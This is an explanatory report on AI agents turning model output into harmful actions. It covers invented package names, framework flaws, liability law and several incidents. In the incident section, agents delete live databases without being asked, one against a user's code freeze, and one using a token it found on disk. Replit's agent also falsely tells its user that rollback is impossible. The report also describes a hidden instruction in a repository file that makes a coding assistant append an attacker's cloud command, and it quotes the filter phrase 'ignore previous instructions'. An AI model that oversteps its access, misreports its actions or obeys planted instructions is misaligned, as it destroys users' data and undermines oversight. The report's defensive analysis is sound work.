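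The newest measurements are in the November 2026 version of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). Five models answered the same set of nearly 40,000 programming questions. Churilov checked the package names in their answers against the live registries, using two methods on two days. The table gives the percentage of package mentions that were invented and the percentage of answers with at least one invented name.

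| Model | Invented, of package mentions | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column partly because it returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. An earlier study used the same questions on models from 2023 and 2024 and found average rates of 5.2% of mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best new model is no better than the best old one, which had a rate of 3.6%. Churilov concludes that the gap between open and commercial models has closed, but the new study included only one open model, DeepSeek V3.2.

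The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach the users of several providers. Churilov estimates that collecting invented names on this scale costs about $1,160 in model fees, and registering them is free. Within six months, people had registered only about 1% of the invented names. The rate was the same for names that Churilov had accidentally made public as for names that had stayed private.

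The registries had already removed malware published under at least 23 of the package names the models suggested, and someone published malware under another after the experiment. The study doesn't show how many people installed these packages.

A validator that only checks whether a package exists would miss some of the most dangerous cases. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of small models that run on a user's own computer, found that half of the package names the models invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes of real ones. Churilov doesn't count a name as invented if someone had registered it before the model used it, so the percentages in the table exclude such mistakes.

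The same problem affects training. Researchers have trained models to avoid invented package names by using the registry to decide which names are real. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the training treats it as correct. A list of developer-approved packages doesn't have this weakness, but someone has to review each new package before an agent can install it.

### Who has to fix the flaw

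When a framework runs harmful code that a model wrote at a stranger's request, each party can blame another. The framework author may say that the function works as documented, the application developer that a library should be safe by default, and the model provider that its model only generated text. Thirteen of the flaws that Liu and colleagues reported received identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Those entries name the frameworks, not the applications built on them or the models.

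Starting with the framework is practical because one correction there can protect every application that installs the update. Otherwise, each developer has to notice the danger and deal with it. A GitHub search for six of the vulnerable functions, from LangChain, LlamaIndex and PandasAI, returned 453 repositories.

A framework's fix may not be enough. After LlamaIndex fixed a function that ran generated code, Liu and colleagues bypassed the fix through a third-party library. They had also reported a function in the framework Langroid that ran a model's code without checking it. Ma and colleagues cite a 2025 CVE entry for a similar flaw in a different Langroid function. Running the application in a sandbox would have given some protection from these flaws, even before anyone found them.

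The ComfyUI component is a harder case, because its purpose is to run code that a model writes for the user. If it runs on the user's own computer and only the user writes the prompts, a user who attacks it gains no power they didn't already have. If it runs on a shared server, or if the prompt includes text from a stranger's file, the same code is a serious vulnerability. Whoever installs the component can know which situation applies, unlike its author.

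The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides the responsibility further. One MCP server, `aws-mcp-server`, had a tool for running commands on Amazon's cloud service. The security company Snyk showed that the tool would also run an extra command added to the end of a legitimate one. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an attack in which someone hides an instruction in a code repository file. A user's coding assistant reads the file, and when the user asks a harmless question about cloud storage, the model adds the attacker's command to its tool call.

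The CVE entry for this flaw lists the server as the affected software. MCP's specification requires servers to validate their inputs, and a fix in the server works with every assistant that connects to it. The server's author could object that such servers often run on the user's own machine, where strangers can't reach them, and that the assistant's developer let text from a file influence the call, but neither objection removes the requirement to validate. A hidden instruction could still ask for a single, properly formed command that deletes stored files, and the corrected server would run it if the user's cloud account allowed it. The assistant's developer could make the assistant ask the user to confirm such a command, and the owner of the cloud account could withhold permission to delete.

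Many vulnerability reports don't lead to a recorded decision about who is responsible. He and colleagues don't explain why maintainers left 33 of their 40 reports unconfirmed. The researchers didn't report some other findings because the code was only a demonstration, the possible damage was small, or documentation or advisories already covered the risk. A warning in the documentation leaves the developer to check the model's output, but the developer may never read the warning.

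Even a maintainer who accepts a report may find the flaw hard to fix. Ma and colleagues asked 20 combinations of coding agents and models to repair the 41 flaws. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed only the security tests or only the tests of normal function. The agents did especially badly on flaws in generated queries, tool calls and displayed output, and 16 of the 20 combinations repaired no flaws in at least one of these categories.

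## Reported incidents in which an agent's commands destroyed data

The vulnerabilities described so far need an attacker, or a researcher acting as one. An agent, a model that makes a series of tool calls to finish a task, can also destroy data when no one intends harm. The evidence for five such reports, from July 2025 to October 2026, is uneven. In two, both the customer and the company gave accounts. Two others rest on Reddit posts, and in the fifth the broadcaster denies that an agent was involved.

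### Replit: one database for testing and for live data

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from a user's descriptions. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database after nine days, including 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

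Lemkin had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing. The freeze was only text in the conversation, and SaaStr says that Replit's design offered no way to enforce one. The deletion reached live data because Replit used the same database for testing and the real application. SaaStr partly blames itself for never suspecting this.

The agent's own statements are the least reliable part of the story. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked at empty query results. It also said that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible. The rollback worked, as Lemkin acknowledged in a post that appears in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SaaStr treats the false statement as deception, but it also says that the agent couldn't read Replit's documentation. The Stack quotes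 a passage from that documentation describing a rollback that covers database changes. A model without the documentation could be wrong about the rollback without concealing anything.

Some details also differ between accounts. SaaStr says Lemkin warned the agent eleven times, in capitals, not to change code during the freeze. The Register quotes his remark about the eleven warnings right after describing a database of 4,000 invented people, so the warnings may have been about something else.

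Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced separate databases for development and production, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database, and publishing the application copies changes in that database's structure to the production database. If the agent deletes a table in development and nobody notices, publishing the application could delete it from the production database too.

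### PocketOS: a token for managing domains

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, its founder was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, says that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it came across a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an API token, a string that works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. It then used the token to send this request to Railway, the company that hosted the database:

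```text
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Railway deleted the volume, which is the storage that holds the database's files, and the backups attached to it without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds. The newest copy he could restore himself was three months old. On Saturday morning, people were arriving to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of who they were, so he spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

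Railway's reply confirms most of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that Railway's API carried out the request as it would have for any other program. But he and Crane disagree about the token and the backups.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could delete volumes. He writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including some tied to one project or environment, and that this one covered Crane's whole account because the steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* calls the same token a "root API token", which matches Crane's complaint that every Railway token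 is "effectively root".

Both men may be partly right. The project and environment tokens that Abdelwahab describes work only within a given project or environment. He also mentions finer permissions, but those are for third-party applications that act on a user's behalf. If the domains belonged to the production environment, a token limited to that environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

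Crane cites Railway's documentation, which says that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the customer now has all its data back. Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery, and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says it came two days after the deletion. Mallett describes a 30-hour outage, but Crane's post says he had waited 30 hours to hear whether Railway could recover the data. By then his customers were working again from the old copy, with gaps. Mallett also says that Anthropic operates Cursor, whereas Crane describes Cursor as a separate product running Anthropic's model.

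Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and presents its answer as a confession. Futurism warns that his account leans heavily on this self-diagnosis. A model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, so the answer isn't a record of what caused the request. The answer quotes a rule forbidding destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code. Read literally, the rule didn't cover the deletion, because the agent made it through a web request.

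### A live database in the wrong argument

In July 2026 a developer described on Reddit how Claude Opus 5 had emptied the database of a personal website. Antipov (2026) retells the post in Russian in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure.

The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure through migrations, which are files listing each change in order. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of the structure. Prisma can use a disposable "shadow" database for this, which it empties and rebuilds from the migrations. The agent gave the live database's address in the argument `--shadow-database-url`, so Prisma emptied the live database.

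The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost its users and reviews, nearly 130 entries about software tools, and 21 comparison pages. Two tables disappeared altogether because the outdated migration files didn't include them. The agent then stopped and reported the damage without being asked. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild part of the site. Antipov's article includes no reply from Anthropic, Prisma or Supabase, which hosted the database.

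This case is the closest to the refund of 480.00. The command existed and accepted a database address as an argument. The only error was that the agent supplied the address of the wrong database. The word "diff" suggests a harmless comparison, and a filter that searched commands for "delete" or "drop" would have let this one through.

### A vanished post and a denied report

TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports a developer's September 2026 claim that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The claim is uncertain. It comes from a Reddit post that no longer exists, and TechRadar's headline includes the word "allegedly". If the figures are right, the agent deleted about 470 files a second on average, so a developer who stopped it after ten seconds would already have lost nearly 4,700.

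The television case may not involve an agent. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, from unnamed sources, that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of a series, *The Challenge Sverige*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) adds that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and didn't know of any AI involvement. The same day, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) called the claims disputed.

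TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent had acted independently and blamed human error and a failed backup. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that this didn't quite rule out AI, since a person can make a mistake while using an agent. Priestley (2026) later reported, in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, that TV4's investigation found human error, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, but the editors have to cut the series again and the premiere has moved from November to 2027.

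TV4 has an obvious interest in how the story looks, and nobody outside the company has published evidence either way. Still, a named director and an investigation outweigh unnamed sources, so the case probably doesn't belong on a list of damage caused by agents.

### The five checks

The table applies the five checks to each report. It takes the two Reddit posts at their word.

| Incident | Form: did it parse? | Schema: did it fit? | Value: was it what the user wanted? | Permission: was it allowed? | Effect: could it be undone? |
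|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes | Yes | No | The agent's access allowed it; the user had forbidden it | Yes, by rollback |
| PocketOS | Yes | Yes | No | The token allowed it; nobody had asked for it | Only by Railway |
| Live database reset | Yes | Yes | No | The agent's access allowed it | Partly, from backups |
| 48,218 files | Yes | Yes | No | The agent's access allowed it | Unclear |
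| Television season | No agent command, according to TV4 | No agent command | No | Unclear | No, but the raw footage survives |

Most of the entries for form and schema are inferences from the fact that the commands ran, because only the PocketOS request and the Prisma command are public in any detail. Coding agents usually work through a shell, and a tool that runs shell commands typically accepts any string, so constrained decoding would have had nothing to block. The PocketOS request also had to fit Railway's schema, and it did, since `volumeDelete` is a real operation and the volume's identifier was valid.

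In all four agent cases, the first failure was in the value, since nobody wanted those rows, volumes or files deleted. Another control on permission or effect could have stopped the mistake or limited the damage. At PocketOS, Railway's API checked whether the token was valid for the operation, but had no means of detecting that the agent's task concerned only staging.

Unlike a stricter format, a narrower set of tools could have helped. An agent that can only restart a service and read its logs can't request the deletion of a volume. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server partly because it offers only predefined tools. But an agent that also has a shell and finds a token on disk can bypass those tools, which is how the PocketOS agent reached the API.

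The pattern also partly reflects which incidents get reported. A command that doesn't parse destroys nothing, so it never appears in such a table, and a deletion that the user reverses in a minute is unlikely to become news. Reported cases will therefore tend to involve syntactically correct commands and data that was hard to recover, even if agents fail in many other ways.

### Cheap measures and who could have taken them

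The simplest safeguard for PocketOS's data already existed in Railway's dashboard, which held deleted volumes for 48 hours so that the user could cancel. Abdelwahab had described the software behind this delay in another post. Only deletions through the API skipped the delay, and Railway, as the system owner, extended it to the API within days of the incident. Crane could also have limited the damage by keeping a recent copy of the database with another company.

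Crane's first demand is a confirmation step that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to the owner. This would probably have stopped the nine-second deletion. With a delay, nobody has to judge the request when it arrives, but the delay only helps if someone notices the loss within 48 hours.

In the July incident, Prisma emptied the website's tables but left the volume in place, so a delay on volume deletion wouldn't have saved the data. The developer could have given the agent a copy of the database instead. A small script could also have compared the addresses of the shadow and live databases and stopped if they matched, although two different addresses can lead to the same database. A read-only account would have been too restrictive, because the agent's job required changing the database's structure.

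Replit was in the best position to separate test data from live data because it ran the platform, the agent and the database. Some of its customers had never managed a database and had no reason to suspect that both kinds of data were in the same one. With separate databases, the same command would have destroyed only Lemkin's test data.

The developer could have prevented the loss of the 48,218 files by keeping a copy on another machine or by running the agent in a sandbox that exposed only a duplicate of the folder. The maker of a coding tool could also have it move deleted files to a holding folder by default, though this would catch only deletions made through the tool's own functions, not every command an agent runs in a shell.

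The television company needed a working backup, regardless of who or what deleted the edit. In the PocketOS and Replit incidents, the data was recoverable but the customer didn't know it. Restoring a copy once beforehand would have revealed either problem. This test takes an afternoon, and the application's developer can do it without help from the host or the model's provider.

Written instructions gave the least protection. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, and Crane says that his project and Cursor both had safety rules. Crane also quotes Cursor's documentation, which promises guardrails that can stop commands harmful to production. The PocketOS request went out through `curl`, an ordinary program for contacting web addresses, and only the text of the request mentioned deletion. To detect the danger, a guardrail has to interpret that text for every service an agent might contact, whereas Railway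 needed to handle only its own operations.

### Rates, causes and near misses

One larger collection, Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells software for controlling agents, so it gains if companies find the number alarming. Even a complete count wouldn't give a failure rate, because nobody has published how many sessions agents have run with access to live systems. If there had been a million such sessions, 188 failures would be about one in 5,300, and if there had been a billion, about one in 5.3 million.

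The count of failures could be too high or too low. A list compiled from news reports before TV4's denial would probably have included the television season. Other cases never reach the news. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway customer johanstivenrengifo reports asking the company's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. The agent deleted the database and its volume, which held about 400 megabytes of backups, and set up an empty replacement. The forum thread has no replies, and the customer marked it as solved. Abdelwahab says that the built-in agent holds all destructive operations for the user to review, but the customer's post doesn't mention a review step.

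The people reporting these incidents also have their own interests in how they are told. Crane had contacted lawyers and invited reporters to write to him. Much of Railway's reply is about its own products for agents. The most dependable statements are those that count against whoever made them, such as Railway's admission that its API had no undo, Masad's that the agent could reach production, and SaaStr's that it had never checked whether the databases were separate.

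None of the cases shows whether an agent is more dangerous than a person with the same access. An engineer could have pasted the wrong address into Prisma, and at Mastiff, if TV4 is right, a person destroyed months of editing. Comparing the two would require logs of the commands that people and agents run on similar systems with the same permissions.

Hosting companies could supply some of the missing data. Railway now delays deletions, and each time a customer cancels one that an agent requested, the company has evidence that the delay prevented an incident. If Railway recorded which requests came from agents and published the totals, developers would learn how often agents try to delete something their users want to keep.

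## What security guidance, contracts and law say about who must check

Security guidance is voluntary, a contract binds only the parties that agreed to it, and a law applies to everyone within its scope. According to most guidance, whoever builds or runs the application should check the model's output. Under providers' standard contracts, the developer pays for most mistakes that get through. From 9 December 2026, new European rules will let some customers claim compensation from the developer and sometimes from the provider.

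### Treating the model as a user

OWASP's 2025 entry on improper output handling covers applications that pass a model's output to other software without enough validation. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so connecting a model to a function gives them indirect access to that function. OWASP therefore advises developers to treat the model "as any other user" and validate its responses before they reach the application's functions.

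Web developers have long done this with human users. A shop would check the login, the order and the price before paying a refund amount that a customer typed into a form, as the `check_refund` function does for the assistant. OWASP's other recommendations, such as parameterised queries, encoding and logging, are also work for the developer. The entry has no recommendations for the company that serves the model.

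The guidance does mention people who write extensions, which are add-ons the model can call. In one scenario, a chatbot passes its response directly to an extension with administrative functions, and the extension shuts down for maintenance. The chatbot's developer could have checked the response before passing it on, and the extension's author could have checked it on arrival.

The comparison with a user is imperfect because a model may have more access than a user does. A customer's login gives access to one person's orders, but a shop may run its assistant under a single account that can reach every customer's orders. OWASP warns that such extra privileges make an attack more damaging.

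In the edition that OWASP (2026) published in August, excessive agency rose from sixth in 2025 to third of ten risks, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Excessive agency means giving a model more power to act than it should have. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. OWASP (2026) says in its September announcement that the new edition draws on thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that supports the project, adds that the experts' ranking and the incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency.

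The new order doesn't show that unchecked output has become less dangerous, because the ranks are relative and some incidents fit both headings. If an assistant deletes a database with a query nobody checked, one analyst might blame the missing check, and another might blame the account's permission to delete.

### Lowering the model's privileges

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into doing something the attacker doesn't have permission to do. Developers can usually fix such a program, but David C argues that they can't fully fix a language model, because it has no firm boundary between instructions and data. He recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He says the task may not suit a language model if an organisation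 can't tolerate the remaining risk.

He also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Once the shop's assistant had read the customer's delivery notes, it would have only the customer's privileges. Customers can ask for refunds but can't issue them, so the assistant could only submit a request, and separate code or a member of staff would decide whether to pay.

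This is stricter than treating the model as an ordinary user, because the model's permissions depend on what it has read. It would also change how the shop works, since an assistant can hardly handle a complaint without reading the customer's message. But the shop could still automate most refunds if its own code compared each request with the order record.

David C warns against filters that look for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can reword the phrases endlessly. He considers failed tool calls a more useful warning, because attackers usually need to refine their attempts, so an organization that logs failures has some chance of noticing the attack.

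### What governments recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, divides the work among more parties than OWASP does. Each part names its main audience, such as vendors, who supply agents, or operators, who run them.

| Stage | Main audience | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|---|
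| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own identity and minimal permissions |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Build in safe defaults and a way to roll back |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Make agents stop and ask a person when a case is uncertain |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Validate outputs and require approval for costly actions |

A shop that builds and runs its own assistant is both developer and operator, so it has nearly all of these duties. If it buys a finished assistant instead, it is only the operator and shares the work of validating outputs with the vendor.

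The agencies advise confirming critical details against several sources. The order record is the most useful source for the refund. The agencies also suggest having agents check each other's outputs, but two agents that read the same misleading delivery notes may make the same mistake.

In one of their scenarios, which resembles the shop, an agent sorts support tickets and looks up account details, and its permissions are checked only at start-up. An attacker who has taken over a scheduling add-on uses those old permissions, then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions on every call would have made this harder.

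The agencies also recommend credentials that expire when a job is finished. If Crane's token had expired once he set up his web domains, the agent that found it later couldn't have used it to delete PocketOS's data. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. For now, the agencies would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A refund of 20.00 may qualify, but unrestricted access to the payment account surely doesn't.

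The guidance offers little to owners of programs that other companies' agents call. A payment service, for example, can cap or delay refunds, but it is not the developer, vendor or operator of the shop's assistant.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still gathering opinions. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), NIST asked for comments by 9 March on controls applied in the model, in the surrounding system and by people. It also asked what information model developers should give to companies that build on their models, and how widely those companies use methods for undoing an agent's actions. In February, NIST started a programme to develop technical standards for agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026).

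NIST is still preparing more detailed advice. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a plan to select security controls from NIST's general catalogue for different kinds of AI. (An executive order in September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.) The plan includes separate sets of controls for single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. By the page's October update, NIST had published an outline only for predictive AI.

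The law firm Pillsbury expects NIST's work on agents to influence what buyers require of their suppliers, and possibly what regulators expect. If a retailer's contract requires its software supplier to follow the NIST controls, that advice becomes binding on the supplier, although no law requires it.

### What providers promise in their contracts

Most small businesses accept a provider's standard terms. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 both make the customer responsible for evaluating whether output suits its purpose, including by human review where appropriate. Google Cloud warns in its terms from the same period that generated output may be inaccurate and isn't designed to meet the customer's legal obligations.

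All three companies promised to defend customers against certain claims that the service infringes someone else's intellectual property. This indemnity covers a publisher's copyright claim but not an excessive refund. All three also generally capped their liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, with exceptions that vary by contract. Providers revise these terms, and large customers can negotiate their own, so a shop has to read the version it accepted.

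Suppose the shop paid a provider 3,000 in the past year, and its assistant then overpaid 100 customers by 432.00 each, a total loss of 43,200. Even if the provider had broken the contract, under a cap of this kind the shop would still bear at least 40,200 of the loss. The shop would also have difficulty proving a breach, because the contract makes the shop responsible for evaluating the output. Its case would be stronger if the provider had broken a promise that output would fit a schema, though providers' documentation lists exceptions to that promise.

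System owners also try to pass on the risk. In October 2026 the bank JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give their login details to an AI agent would bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The bank sees only a valid login and a payment instruction, so it can't tell whether the customer wanted the payment. It can delay unusual payments or ask for confirmation, but it has less reason to do so if customers bear the losses.

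### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, explicitly including software, even if they weren't careless. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, the directive's introductory text counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

The directive covers products that a company first supplies or uses commercially in the EU after 8 December 2026. An assistant that a shop launched in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, and some countries are late in passing theirs. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government hadn't yet put a bill before parliament. Customers there may have to rely on the existing law for a while.

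A company counts as a manufacturer if it develops a product for its own use or sells another company's product under its own name. The shop is therefore the manufacturer of any assistant it builds itself. If it buys a finished assistant, the manufacturer is the supplier whose name is on it.

The model provider and the framework author may be liable as makers of components. A component can be software or a digital service that a product needs to work, which seems to describe a model reached over the internet. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the product's maker or the component's maker. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity, so if a volunteer's library causes the damage, the shop may have to pay but not the volunteer.

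The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include logs of tool calls. The court presumes the product was defective if the company refuses, or if there was an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. The company can try to disprove the presumption in either case.

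### Whether a wrong output is a defect

Under the European Union's directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect. A court has to consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses and the effect of other products that people can be expected to connect to it.

A provider could argue that all language models make mistakes, that its documentation warns of them, and that the shop connected the model to its systems without a check. The injured customer could reply that this use was foreseeable, since OpenAI's guide lists refunds among the tools a developer might offer. No court has yet applied the new rules, so nobody knows how much weight judges will give a warning.

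The maker of a component isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. If the shop pastes the `reason` field into a shell command, the provider can argue that the shop's design caused the defect. This defence would be much weaker for a flaw in the software that serves the model, like the one in vLLM.

Under the directive, manufacturers can't defend themselves by showing that a product was safe at launch if the defect results from a missing safety update that was within their control. This matters for providers and commercial framework authors, who often keep updating their software after a developer has started to use it. If a product is meant to prevent damage, its failure to do so also counts towards a finding that it is defective. A company that sells a validator as protection against harmful tool calls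 could therefore face claims if the validator lets one through.

### Who pays for a refund and for lost photographs

The new rules don't help the shop recover the 432.00, because only individuals can claim under the European Union's directive, and only for injury, damaged property, or destroyed or corrupted data. They can't claim for property used exclusively for work, data used professionally, or purely financial losses. The shop can ask the customer to return the excess, or rely on its contract with whoever supplied the assistant.

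The law treats data differently. Suppose the shop also prints photo books and stores its customers' pictures. Someone writes a harmful command in a complaint, the model copies it into `reason`, and the shell runs it, deleting another customer's family photographs. The photographs are private data, so their owner can claim compensation from the shop. The attacker's role doesn't reduce what the shop owes, but a customer whose own fault caused the deletion might receive less or nothing.

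The claim covers material losses, such as the cost of recovering the pictures. Compensation for the distress depends on national law. If the shop restores everything from a backup at no cost to the customer, there is probably no material loss to compensate.

The customer may also have a claim under data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to protect personal data against accidental destruction, and people harmed by a breach of the regulation can claim compensation. The product liability directive leaves those rights intact.

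| What happens | Who bears the loss at first | Who else may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| A customer receives 480.00 instead of 48.00 | Shop | The customer, by returning 432.00, or the assistant's supplier if its contract allows a claim |
| A customer receives 0.48 instead of 48.00 | Customer | Shop, which still owes the rest |
| A customer's family photographs disappear | Customer | Shop, and the maker of a defective component |
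| A wedding photographer's stored work disappears | Photographer | Shop, under their contract or general national law |
| The shop's own order records disappear | Shop | Hosting company or other supplier, usually up to a cap |

PocketOS's bookings would belong in the last row. They were business data, so the directive wouldn't have covered their loss even if it had already applied.

A contract can't limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person under the directive, so the provider's cap has no effect on a claim by the owner of the photographs. The cap may matter if the shop pays that customer and then tries to recover the money from the provider, because national law governs claims between companies. A small software company can have the manufacturer that uses its component waive such claims altogether, but large providers don't get this special protection.

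### What European law leaves open

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims, but withdrew it. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about bringing such rules back. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, an Italian member, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI product.

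The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does divide duties, but it uses the word "provider" differently. An AI Act provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional work. The shop would be an AI Act provider if it built its assistant and a deployer if it bought one. Companies that make general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have separate duties, including informing those who build on a model about its capabilities and limits. This is close to what NIST asked about in its January questions.

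The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. A refund assistant probably isn't one, but David C's example of a system that scores CVs is, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The AI Act provider must make such a system adequately accurate, resistant to manipulation and possible for people to oversee. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system and monitor how it works. If a hidden line in a CV gets a candidate approved, regulators could therefore ask the provider why the system was easy to manipulate and ask the employer whether anyone was supervising it.

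These duties don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system took effect in August 2026, so the shop's customers should know that they are talking to software. But the Act doesn't require anyone to compare the refund with the order.

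The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products with digital elements, deals more directly with defaults. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to supply products in a secure default configuration and to take care when they include other companies' components. These duties apply from 11 December 2027. They would probably cover a commercial coding tool that people install on their computers, but are less likely to cover an assistant that exists only on the shop's website.

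Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and give a first warning within 24 hours. If the authorities publish totals, these reports could supply some of the missing evidence about how often attackers use the flaws that researchers find.

### Blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in defence that the AI acted on its own. A defendant can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. The shop could therefore point to a defect in the model and the provider to the missing validator, and the law doesn't decide between them.

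Air Canada tried a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the airline's website where the rule was that travellers couldn't apply after the trip. The airline refused to refund the difference in fare.

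The tribunal rejected Air Canada's position, which it described as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt received about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot's mistake misled a person; no other program acted on it. Still, the ruling suggests that if a shop's assistant promises a customer too much, a similar tribunal might hold the shop responsible to the customer, even if another company built the assistant. Moffatt claimed only against the airline, so the tribunal didn't have to consider whether a supplier should share the cost.

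### The argument over defaults

People who want the developer to be responsible for checking the output point out that only the developer knows what it is for and which program will receive it. The developer also chooses which tools the assistant gets. If providers had to pay for every bad choice, they might raise prices for everyone or refuse to support useful tools such as refunds.

The opposing view is that the framework's author should be responsible, because the author can remove a danger that every developer using the framework would otherwise have to notice. Since the 1970s, many legal economists have followed Guido Calabresi in arguing that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. For a flaw in a shared library, that is usually the library's author.

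The history of SQL injection gives this view some support. David C recounts that the attack became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010. After a decade of data breaches, better defaults and methods made it rare on websites. He fears the same pattern will repeat with prompt injection as companies add language models to most of their applications.

But the comparison supports only some defaults. A library can bind values to query parameters automatically because that is right for nearly any shop's database, but its author can't know the right refund for a missing item. A provider or framework author can prevent unsafe code execution, enforce a schema's limits and make deletions reversible without knowing anything about the shop's customers. For example, the function in Anthropic's TypeScript kit removes a schema's maximum without checking it afterwards, and a validator in the kit could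 enforce that limit for every developer who uses it.

Safe defaults also have drawbacks. If a framework asked for approval before every tool call, developers with harmless tools such as the horoscope would soon turn the feature off, and some would forget to turn it back on for refunds. Volunteers who write free software may also lack both the time and the money to take on legal duties, which helps explain the exemption in the European Union's directive.

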